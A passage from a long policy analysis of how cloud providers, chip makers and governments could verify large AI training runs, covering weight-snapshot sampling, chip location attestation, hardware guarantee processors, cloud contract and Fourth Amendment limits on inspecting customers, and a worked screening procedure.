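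A perfect match still doesn't prove the work was allowed. If the customer hid DNA sequences in what looks like ordinary text, the trusted cluster would train on the same disguised data and get the same weights. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of check is an unsolved problem.

### Looking for undeclared work

A customer with 60,000 chips could also pass every repeat test on its declared jobs while running a prohibited one on other chips. Shavit proposes to look for such jobs by sampling chips as well as transcripts. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, along with a hash. An inspector would later pick some chips at random, and the customer would have to show where each snapshot came from. For a training job, the customer would point to the matching place in a transcript, and the two sides would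 repeat enough of the training to confirm the match. A snapshot that fits no declared job would be evidence of a hidden one.

Snapshots would be a good test of a customer that claims to run only inference. The weights of a finished model don't change, so each snapshot should match part of a model the customer has declared. The inspector could check this by comparing hashes, with almost no need to re-run any computation.

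The sampling formula applies here too, with f as the share of snapshots that come from the hidden job. To exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, the hidden job would need at least 22% of the customer's chip time, even at the full 16-bit rate. Checking 13 random snapshots would give a 95% chance of finding it. The inspector would need about 140 snapshots for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 1,400 for 10²⁴ FLOP. These numbers are small for a customer of this size. A real job would run below full speed and take a larger share of chip time, so fewer snapshots would be needed.

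Sampling snapshots could therefore reveal much smaller hidden jobs than power readings can. But the snapshots have to be genuine, and the customer must not be able to predict them and clear the memory just beforehand. Shavit relies on hardware features in the chip to guarantee that the firmware is running, and acknowledges that many chips already sold don't have them. The inspector also needs a complete list of the customer's chips, since an unlisted chip will never be sampled. A cloud provider has such a list for its own data centres. Shavit proposes that governments track chips that customers buy and install themselves, from the factory onwards.

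## What a chip maker can check after the sale

A chip maker could help keep such a list, because it knows the identity of every chip it has made. But after the sale it is in a much weaker position than a cloud provider. It often sells through server manufacturers and resellers, so it may never bill the company that ends up using the chips. It cannot enter that company's building without permission, watch its network or turn off its power. It still has only what it built into the product: the firmware (low-level software inside the chip), the drivers that let a computer use the chip, and the secret keys the chip uses to sign attestation reports.

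### What firmware, drivers and keys allow

The keys let the maker confirm that a chip is genuine. Nvidia does this through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. According to Nvidia, a small program on the owner's server collects an attestation report from each GPU, daily or on request, and an Nvidia server then marks the report as a pass or a fail. The check works on Blackwell and Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper chips, so the customer with 60,000 H100s could not use it. A pass shows that the report came from a genuine, unmodified chip, but not who is using the chip or for what.

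The same program collects readings of power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and the connections between GPUs. These overlap with the counters in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, so a chip maker that received them often enough could in principle look for training. But Nvidia first offered the program as software that customers install themselves and can customise, so an owner with something to hide could leave it off some servers or alter the readings before sending them. The chip's signature would not expose this, because it covers the firmware and settings but not the power draw.

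A maker can also refuse to supply the customer with new drivers, updates, software licences or more chips. None of this stops a chip that already works. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

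### Estimating location from signal delay

A chip's keys can also help to show where it is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose an owner declares that a GPU is in Singapore, and a landmark there gets the GPU's reply 6 milliseconds after sending a query. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 6-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 600 kilometres. Even over a radio link at the full speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 900 kilometres. The GPU can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

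A slow answer proves much less, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply might be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Singapore. The owner can add delay but can't remove it, so the method can confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but not that a distant chip was smuggled. Each millisecond the chip takes to produce the signature also adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty, which matters near a border. Using several landmarks narrows the area. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

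Smugglers could keep a chip offline, or extract its key and use it to answer from a computer in Singapore. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, still concludes that the most robust and feasible way to verify location is this method combined with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It predicts that such a system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

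The test's main shortcoming for checking what a customer is building is that a GPU in Singapore passes whether its user is a local bank or a developer in Shanghai renting it over the internet.

### Nvidia's software and its position on remote shut-off

When Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025, Reuters reported that the software could estimate a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide relays the claim that this is about as accurate as looking up a location by internet address. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

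Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to check chips at customers' sites after shipment. At the time of the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the largest cluster Oracle advertises.

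Nvidia runs the service itself, but CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that check location, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker earns money from each sale, so it has little reason to look for chips it should not have sold.

Nvidia can't use the software to switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong country, according to TechSpot. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, but it opposes built-in off-switches. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which it published in August 2025, argues that such a switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government project that offered strong encryption but gave the government a way in. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip.

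The argument is strong against remote shut-off, because Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, and anyone who stole the controlling key could disable them all. It is much weaker against a chip that can only sign a reply to a landmark.

### What suspicion cost Nvidia in China

Nvidia published that statement days after China's internet regulator announced that it had summoned the company over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this, and MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief security officer repeated the denial.

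The regulator's accusation was enough to make Nvidia defend all its chips in public, without any need to show that the H20 contained either feature. Less than three months earlier, members of Congress had introduced a bill to require location checks on exported chips, which must have made the accusation easier to believe. A seller can therefore be hurt when its own government discusses monitoring, even if the seller has not built any.

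It is much harder to establish how many sales were lost because of this. In January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, describes the decision as a shift in position. It also describes Beijing as weighing its need for AI chips against its wish to encourage domestic ones. A government that wants to encourage domestic chips has a reason to raise security fears about foreign ones, whether or not it believes them.

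### The chip-security bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to Legis1. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

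The Act might not change the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply with it as drafted: facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. Only the signals would need the timing method. A company's own statement would be little better than the declaration it was meant to check.

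The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in November 2026 Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could of course meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster's account is more believable now that Nvidia has announced, on 30 November, that it would require overseas neoclouds to use location software.

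Adding location reporting to chips is harder than supporters sometimes suggest. The CAIS Action Fund argues that it would take little work because chips already transmit temperature and power readings. But those readings normally go to software that the owner controls, and a smuggler will not willingly forward them to the chip maker.

In July 2026 congressional negotiators planned to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package.

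### A sealed processor beside the chip

A chip maker would have to change the hardware to learn anything reliable about the work itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, can read everything going in and out, and signs statements about what the chip has done. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key and, if the owner chooses, destroys the chip.

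The guarantee processors can add up their records across many chips by exchanging signed messages. If all 60,000 of the customer's chips had one, each processor would issue receipts showing how many operations its chip performed and for which job. When a job moved to other chips, its running total would move with it. If the largest training job used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the system could release a single signed statement that no run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, without revealing the actual figure.

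Such a statement also covers undeclared work, unlike an attestation or a proof about one job. If 600 of the chips issued no receipts for the whole 90 days, the verifier could calculate that they performed at most 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the full 16-bit rate. But the statement applies only to chips on the list, and software still has to decide which operations belong to the same run. A customer might save a half-trained model, alter the file and reload it as a new model, so the system would need to treat any model without a record as having an unknown history.

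O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, describe narrower devices. One produces verifiable reports on a training run. Another encrypts the links between chips. It could show which chips worked together and, if a regulator required it, limit how many can do so. Ansari warns that better methods for training across distant sites are making such limits less useful.

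A third mechanism is an offline licence, which the chip needs to run at full speed. In one version Ansari describes, an expired licence cuts performance to 1%. O'Gara and colleagues list the parts such mechanisms might need, including secure clocks and counters that can only go up. Such a counter would prevent an owner from resetting a training total by restarting the machine.

### What exists and what needs new silicon

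| Check | What it needs | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that a chip is genuine | Keys already in the chip | In use on Blackwell and Rubin |
| Estimating location | Those keys and landmark servers | Software in use; strong protection against tampering needs research |
| Collecting health readings | Existing counters and the owner's consent | In use |
| Counting operations in a way the owner cannot alter | New circuits | No working prototype |
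| Licences that expire | New circuits | No working prototype |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor and a sealed enclosure | No working prototype |

The H100 already counts its operations, but its designers meant those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. Stronger protection would need little space on the chip. One licensing design spreads 10,000 security blocks over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would account for about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

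Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work began in January 2027, the new chips would be widespread enough sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, a developer could avoid them by using older chips.

### Could the hardware become a remote control?

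Anyone who can withhold a licence can also shut down another country's data centres. Ansari considers this objection more political than technical, since many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could disable. The same objection applies to Petrie and colleagues' design. They suggest that guarantee processors could be required to install a firmware update every three months or stop the chip from working, which would let whoever signs the updates disable every chip by refusing to sign.

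Petrie and colleagues reply that enforcement is optional, because the owner can choose to use the processor only to prove selected facts. They add that anyone could inspect the design and that nobody could trigger the tamper response remotely. If states want binding rules, changing those rules could require several governments to agree.

The version without enforcement addresses most of the objection and does not need the compulsory updates. If an owner kept old firmware with a known security hole, the verifier could reject the chip's receipts, as it would an outdated attestation report, but the chip would keep working. Buyers would still have to verify that the sealed processor matched the published design.

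Such checks might not stay voluntary. In less than a year, Nvidia went from offering its fleet software as an opt-in service to requiring it for overseas neoclouds. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, who worried that the new US rules would slow business with properly vetted customers. He said that if promising to install the software would help get GPUs approved, "by all means, we're going to do it."

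## What inspecting customers costs a provider in trust

A cloud provider that opened a customer's files could answer many questions that outside checks leave open, such as whether the training data contained DNA sequences or whether a supposed inference service was changing its model's weights. But the large providers promise in their contracts not to look, and customers trust them with valuable secrets partly because of that promise.

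### What the contracts allow

In its customer agreement, updated in June 2026, AWS promises not to access or use customers' content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It may disclose content to a government or anyone else only to comply with the law or such an order, and must tell the customer about the demand unless that would be illegal.

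Under Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, customers instruct Google to process their data "to provide, secure, and monitor the Services" and to carry out their other instructions. Google's staff may access the data only as far as those instructions strictly require. A customer could reasonably take "monitor" to mean keeping the service running, though the word might also seem to allow compliance checks. Google also accepts no obligation to search customer data for material subject to specific legal requirements.

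*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes similar limits at Microsoft. Microsoft's staff have no access to Azure customers' data by default, and the company gives governments information only in response to a valid legal demand.

The AWS promise makes an exception for what the law requires, so if Congress required providers to inspect large training runs, AWS could do so without breaking its agreement. Without such a law, the agreement gives AWS far more power to stop a customer than to inspect its work. AWS can suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably decides that the customer's activity could expose AWS to liability. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. A customer could therefore lose access to its chips in the middle of a 90-day training run even if AWS had never read its code.

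### What inspection puts at risk

Telemetry can already reveal a model's design and training schedule. An inspector with access to the files would also see how the developer chose and cleaned its data, which experiments failed, and how it kept thousands of chips working together. A rival with that knowledge could save months of work.

A compute provider may also compete with its customer. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would spend tens of billions of dollars leasing computing capacity from xAI, a direct competitor, according to Contrary Research's *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive the AI Boom*. If xAI had to inspect this work, its employees would be reading Anthropic's training code. As with telemetry, xAI could keep the findings from its own researchers or have an outside company do the inspection, but an engineer who had read the code would still remember what it did after changing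 jobs.

Inspectors' copies and logs would also give intruders something new to steal. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how the research company SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. At one provider, each customer had a separate monitoring dashboard, but the key behind SemiAnalysis's dashboard gave access to every customer's records, including those of banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

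The exposed records included live GPU utilisation, NVLink traffic, project names and the number of requests inference services were handling. A compliance classifier would use much the same readings. If a provider also had to keep them for months as evidence, a thief could reconstruct each customer's training history from a single break-in.

At another provider, SemiAnalysis found a series of faults that let one customer run programs in another customer's account. It demonstrated this with two of its own accounts. The providers have since fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that they were rolling out fixes. The tests focused on neoclouds, so they are weaker evidence about the largest cloud companies.

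Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design if a provider's employees can get privileged access to customers' logs without permission. A provider that monitored customers for a regulator would need very similar access. Nanos and colleagues also explain that leading AI developers rent bare-metal clusters and generally limit the provider to read-only access. A regulator would be most interested in these customers, who have already gone to some trouble to restrict providers' access.

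Inspection also changes what a provider can be blamed for. A provider that has never seen a customer's code can honestly deny knowing what the code does. That defense is weaker if the provider read the code and missed a violation, which matters especially under export rules where liability depends on what the provider knew. The provider might also face claims from customers if it leaks their secrets or stops work that was permitted.

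The standard AWS agreement excludes lost profits and caps AWS's liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For a customer that had rented 60,000 H100s for 90 days at an assumed $2 an hour, the cap would be

60,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $259 million.

A leading developer might value its training methods at much more than that, and one spending this much would probably negotiate its own terms.

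### How Microsoft investigated an Israeli military unit

Microsoft has published an unusually full account of investigating a powerful customer without opening its files. In May 2025, the company announced it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI services to harm people in Gaza, or had broken Microsoft's terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

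On 6 August the Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid this. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) identifies the customer as Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit. It adds that leaked Microsoft documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, not all of it necessarily the unit's.

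Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the review had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence about the defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the Guardian's report.

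Smith also wrote that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report on the case, states that Covington and the technical consultants did not access it either. Before the case closed, Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had been within the terms. The second review's factual findings did not change after September.

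Microsoft's records could show how much storage the customer used, where it was and which services went with it, but not that the stored files were phone calls. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The Decoder points out that the investigation therefore did not establish exactly what the unit had stored or how it had used the data.

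According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, some Microsoft engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence, but this did not come out when the company questioned its staff. The institute concludes that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Microsoft has since started an anonymous reporting channel for employees and is tightening its checks before it signs national security contracts, neither of which involves reading customers' files.

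The case offers some hope for enforcing rules without inspection, because business records and insiders' accounts were enough for Microsoft to act. But Microsoft was deciding whether to keep supplying a service. A regulator seeking to fine a developer for illegal training would presumably have to prove more, and a secretive developer might have no employee willing to talk to a newspaper.

### Where customers would go

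Microsoft's decision probably did not end the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's August report, well before Microsoft disabled the services, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the recordings to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

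The Decoder cites a Globes newspaper report that other Israeli defence computing units had moved large parts of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, and that the defence ministry wanted a smaller Microsoft contract from the end of 2026. This is good evidence that a large customer can leave a provider that enforces its terms, but weak evidence that monitoring alone would drive customers away. Microsoft had also cut off services, and the ministry had another reason to move, because Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in Israel specifically to keep government data beyond the reach of foreign regulators.

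A commercial AI developer might find it harder to leave its provider at the moment. Contrary Research reports that rental prices for the four-year-old H100 started rising in 2026, and that brokers say demand exceeds supply by 50 to one. The brokers' accounts are anecdotal, but a customer that needs 60,000 chips cannot count on finding them elsewhere within a month.

The shortage may not last, though, and the largest developers can build their own data centres. If inspection drove a developer to do that, the regulator would lose both the inspection and the independent customer and billing records it had before. A rule that applied to every US provider would stop customers from switching to a less strict American competitor, but not from moving abroad or buying their own machines.

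### When a provider's search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable government searches, so investigators usually need a warrant. It does not restrict a private company acting for its own reasons. But if a company searches mainly to help the government, courts can treat it as the government's agent and apply the same limits. Lu explains that the Supreme Court has set no clear test for this. Lower courts consider factors such as whether the government compelled the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it.

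Many of the relevant cases concern companies that scan customers' files for images of child sexual abuse. US law requires companies to report such images when they find them but does not require them to search. Several appeals courts have therefore treated the scanning as private, and courts have accepted companies' explanation that they scan because the images would damage their business. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have passed the same test, because it required cloud providers to report training runs they knew about but not to look for them. A law requiring providers to read training data would be much harder to defend, because providers don't read it now and have promised customers that they won't.

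Even after a lawful private search, the government may need a warrant to look further. Companies often find abuse images by comparing a file's hash with those of known images. Appeals courts disagree about whether police can open a file without a warrant if software flagged it and no employee had viewed it. One court that allowed this relied on the software's accuracy. A matching hash is very strong evidence that two files are the same, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier wrongly flagged 3% of permitted work. A judge who let police open a file without a warrant because of a hash match might well require one before they open a developer's files because of a power reading.

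Under the US third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu concludes that the doctrine probably applies to records of how much computing a customer bought, but not to the customer's encrypted content.

The Supreme Court has since strengthened the case for protecting content. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, it ruled that police conducted a search when they obtained phone-location records from Google. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that the majority compared these records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Code and training data seem to fit that description. The Court also refused to exempt brief requests, so a quick look at a few files could still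 be a search. But it ruled only on location records, and a company's business data may receive less protection than a person's movements.

Telemetry is harder to classify. Readings that a provider already keeps for maintenance resemble billing records, but those it collects only because a regulator demands them are harder to describe as ordinary business records, particularly if they track a customer's work hour by hour.

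A provider could ask customers to agree in advance to inspection. Lu finds that courts disagree about whether accepting a company's general terms of service gives up constitutional protection. A specific clause negotiated by the customer's lawyers would be better evidence of consent.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects even basic customer records. According to *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024), the Act bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving the government information about customers without legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant. The exceptions are narrow and include the customer's consent and an imminent danger to life. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required cloud providers to report customers' names, addresses and means of payment without legal process, and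 an executive order cannot override a statute. Congress could resolve the conflict by adding an exception.

The Act restricts what a provider tells the government, so it would not stop a provider from using its own billing records to refuse an order. Stanford CIS (2026), a law and technology centre, argues that the Act also requires the government to get a warrant for users' prompts and a model's answers. That would matter to a provider that runs models for its customers as well as renting out chips.

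Encryption raises a separate free speech issue under the First Amendment. Lu argues that the government can probably make providers report plain facts, such as the length of a training run, but that forcing them to write tools to break their own encryption would be compelled speech. Courts have not settled this. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the courts had fully resolved the issue. Some legal scholars also argue that software that only performs a function is not protected speech.

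### What banks' experience suggests

Banks must report transactions they find suspicious, and supporters of compute monitoring often cite this requirement as a model. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 financial year. Few seem to lead to anything the bank hears about. The 19 institutions in a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to further questions from law enforcement. If that rate held for all the reports, fewer than two in every thousand alerts led to such questions.

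This probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that more than 72% of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports filed under the banking rules. That figure covers routine reports of large cash transactions as well as reports of suspicious ones. The trade group also has an interest in showing that much of the effort is wasted, because it represents the companies that pay for the system.

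A compute scheme limited to very large customers would involve far fewer reports. If a provider had 100 such customers and wrongly flagged 3% of them, it would have three false alarms to investigate. But banks can get into serious trouble for missing a criminal and rarely suffer for filing an unnecessary report, so they file when in doubt. Compute providers under similar rules would probably do the same, and each unnecessary report might reveal when a developer was training its next model.

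Banks must also keep their reports secret from the customer, whereas AWS promises to tell customers about government demands where the law allows. Secret reports would especially damage trust in a market where a provider may be reporting on a competitor.

The comparison with banks also supports less than its advocates sometimes suggest. A bank reports on payments it processed itself, and in the 1970s the Supreme Court treated cheques and deposit slips as information customers had shared with their bank. The closest equivalents at a cloud provider are invoices and usage records. Reading a customer's training code is more like opening a safe-deposit box.

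### Who should decide when to look

Supporters of inspection can argue that a privacy agreement binds only the provider and its customer, and that the victims of a biological weapon never agreed to it. A mass killing is also worse than a developer losing some of its lead to leaked secrets, because it can't be undone. The Stored Communications Act already makes an exception for threats to life. Providers could also inspect only the few customers with enough chips for a very large run, which would leave everyone else's privacy intact.

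The argument for opening customers' files is strongest when the files would show whether a customer broke a rule, as they might for a ban on training with DNA sequences. It is weaker for rules about purpose, because even the code may not show what a model is for. The exception for emergencies would seldom apply, since a model that will take three months to train is rarely an imminent threat. A government could still decide that the danger justified routine inspection, but this would expose every large developer's secrets to catch a violation that inspectors might not recognise.

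Requiring a warrant, or at least specific grounds for suspicion, subjects fewer customers to inspection and leaves the decision to someone who does not compete with them. The *Chatrie* investigation illustrates why a judge should approve each step. Police first sought unlimited further data on all 19 phones that had been near a robbery, and according to WilmerHale they narrowed the request to nine phones only because Google insisted. They eventually obtained three names. A telemetry search across all of a provider's customers would also start with no particular suspect. A provider that was also a rival developer might have little reason to insist on a narrower request.

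A careful violator may never look suspicious. Outside checks can give grounds for suspicion, such as when a declared inference service draws power in the pattern of a training run. But a developer that expects these checks will try to defeat them, and if it also refuses to provide an attestation or proof, a judge may have no other evidence.

Other critics think providers should not police their customers at all. An electricity company does not ask what its customers manufacture. A cloud company that can close an account for any reason also offers none of the protections of a court. It might act against an unpopular customer to please its employees or a government, or against a rival to help itself. Smith wrote that "Microsoft is not a government or a country", meaning it could choose which services to offer. Critics could use the same fact to argue that it should not judge whether its customers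 have broken the law.

Still, providers can't be entirely passive. The November export rule already requires due diligence on who uses advanced chips overseas, and only the provider has the invoices and meter readings that a regulator would need. Keeping accurate records and answering lawful requests gives a company much less power over its customers than searching their files and deciding what counts as a violation.

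Requiring specific suspicion before opening a customer's files seems the best rule, provided that regulators don't treat a refusal to supply a proof as suspicious in itself. Otherwise customers would have to choose between supplying the proof and being searched. A law could instead make an attestation or proof a condition of renting enough chips for a very large training run. A customer that refused would lose access to the chips but keep its files private. If investigators later had good reason to open those files, they might have to serve their warrant on the customer, because a provider that rents out confidential machines may have only encrypted data to hand over.

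## A full checking procedure worked through for one provider

Suppose a cloud provider has 20,000 customers who rent AI accelerators. The law says that anyone training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must declare the run to the government first. Two customers are breaking this law by training large models while claiming to run only inference. The provider doesn't know who they are, or that there are two. (The provider, its customers and the law are invented, but the chip speeds and the classifier's error rates are real.)

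Heim and colleagues sketched a process that fits this case. The provider lists the hardware that could train a frontier model efficiently and records how known jobs behave on it. For each customer with enough of that hardware, the provider then verifies the customer's identity, collects a declaration of what will run, compares the declaration with an automated classification of the workload, and follows up on doubtful cases.

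### From 20,000 customers to 160

A customer with fewer than 650 H100s cannot reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, even running them at full speed with 8-bit numbers. The provider works out the equivalent limit for each other chip it offers and uses billing records to clear every customer below it. Suppose this leaves 200 customers.

A quick ownership check has to come before this filter, because a developer could open ten accounts with 500 H100s each. The provider compares payment details, tax numbers and owners across all its accounts and adds up the H100s in those that match. More expensive checks, such as tracing an offshore owner, can wait until only 200 customers remain. Neither check will catch a developer that splits its run among several providers.

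Each of the 200 then declares what kind of job it will run, on how many chips and for how long. Suppose 40 declare a large training run. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold the chips until such a customer proves it has notified the government. All 40 prove this, so they are obeying the law. The other 160, including the two violators, say they will not train a large model.

The provider should collect these declarations before it classifies anything. If it asked for them only after an alarm, a violator could write its declaration to match the readings.

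### Why the order matters

On Rahman and Tajdari's figures, the classifier catches 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work. If those rates applied to customers, it would probably catch both violators whether the provider screened everyone or only the large customers. But screening everyone would produce

19,998 × 0.0306 ≈ 612 false alarms.

| Customers screened | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
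|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 612 | 1 in 310 |
| The 200 large ones | 6 | 1 in 4 |
| The 160 large ones that declared no large training run | 5 | Almost 3 in 10 |

If each alarm took 20 hours to investigate, the false ones would take about 12,000 hours in the first case and 120 in the second.

Even 612 is too low, because it leaves out honest customers who train models. If 3,000 small customers were training small models, the classifier would correctly flag nearly all of them as training, though none would be breaking the law. The same would happen with the 40 large customers that had declared their training.

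Rahman and Tajdari report that when their classifier labelled a run as training, it was right 97.4% of the time. But training made up well over half of their runs. When only two customers in 200 are breaking the rule, the same error rates mean that three in four alarms are false.

These rates are per 30-second window, though, not per customer. Rahman and Tajdari calculated them from 26,496 windows, whereas one chip produces 259,200 in 90 days. If mistakes were independent and the provider investigated after a single flagged window, an honest customer would have a more than 95% chance of a false alarm within 50 minutes, and the provider would soon be investigating all 200 customers.

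The provider could instead investigate only when the classifier flags at least 20% of a day's windows. If mistakes were scattered at random, honest customers would have an average of 3% of their windows flagged and would almost never reach 20%. A violator would still reach 20% even if its disguise hid 57% of its windows.

But the classifier may well get a whole job wrong, so the provider could see either no false alarms or 20. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given what can happen to a customer that a provider wrongly reports.

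### What happens after an alarm

Suppose the provider gets alarms for seven customers, the two violators and five honest ones. One of the seven rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days and says it is running a chatbot. If it were training on all the chips at 34% utilisation, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on day 69. An alarm in the first week therefore leaves about two months to investigate. With 60,000 chips, it would pass the limit on day 6, and the provider would have to investigate much faster.

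*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft about verification between rival states, argues that both sides should agree in advance on how an investigation escalates. The investigation has to end by deciding whether the anomaly was a technical error or deliberate cheating. If cheats can always blame a malfunction, they have little to fear, but if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will collapse. A provider and its customers face both problems too. The following steps could go into the rental contract.

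| Step | Who learns what | Who decides | How the customer can reply | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer | The provider learns more about the job | The provider's compliance staff | Explain the readings or correct the declaration | A few hours of work, or a warning to a violator |
| Request an attestation or proof | The provider learns whether approved software is running | Compliance staff, with the customer choosing the method | Offer other evidence | Engineering time and a slower service |
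| Re-run a sample | A neutral company sees some code and data; the provider sees only the result | A reviewer outside the provider | Challenge the result and ask for a second run | Possible leak of trade secrets |
| Reduce or pause service | The customer's users may notice a failure | A senior manager with no role in sales or AI development | Appeal to the outside reviewer | Up to $240,000 a day in rent, plus lost business |
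| Report to the authority | The authority learns the customer's name and sees the evidence | The provider's legal staff, under rules set by law | Answer the authority and appeal to a court | An investigation and a damaged reputation |

Heim and colleagues compare the first step to a bank asking about a suspicious payment. The chatbot company might reply that it processes large batches of documents every night, and send invoices as evidence. The provider should give the dates and servers involved so that an honest customer can answer. But it shouldn't reveal which features of the readings raised suspicion, because a violator could use them to improve its disguise.

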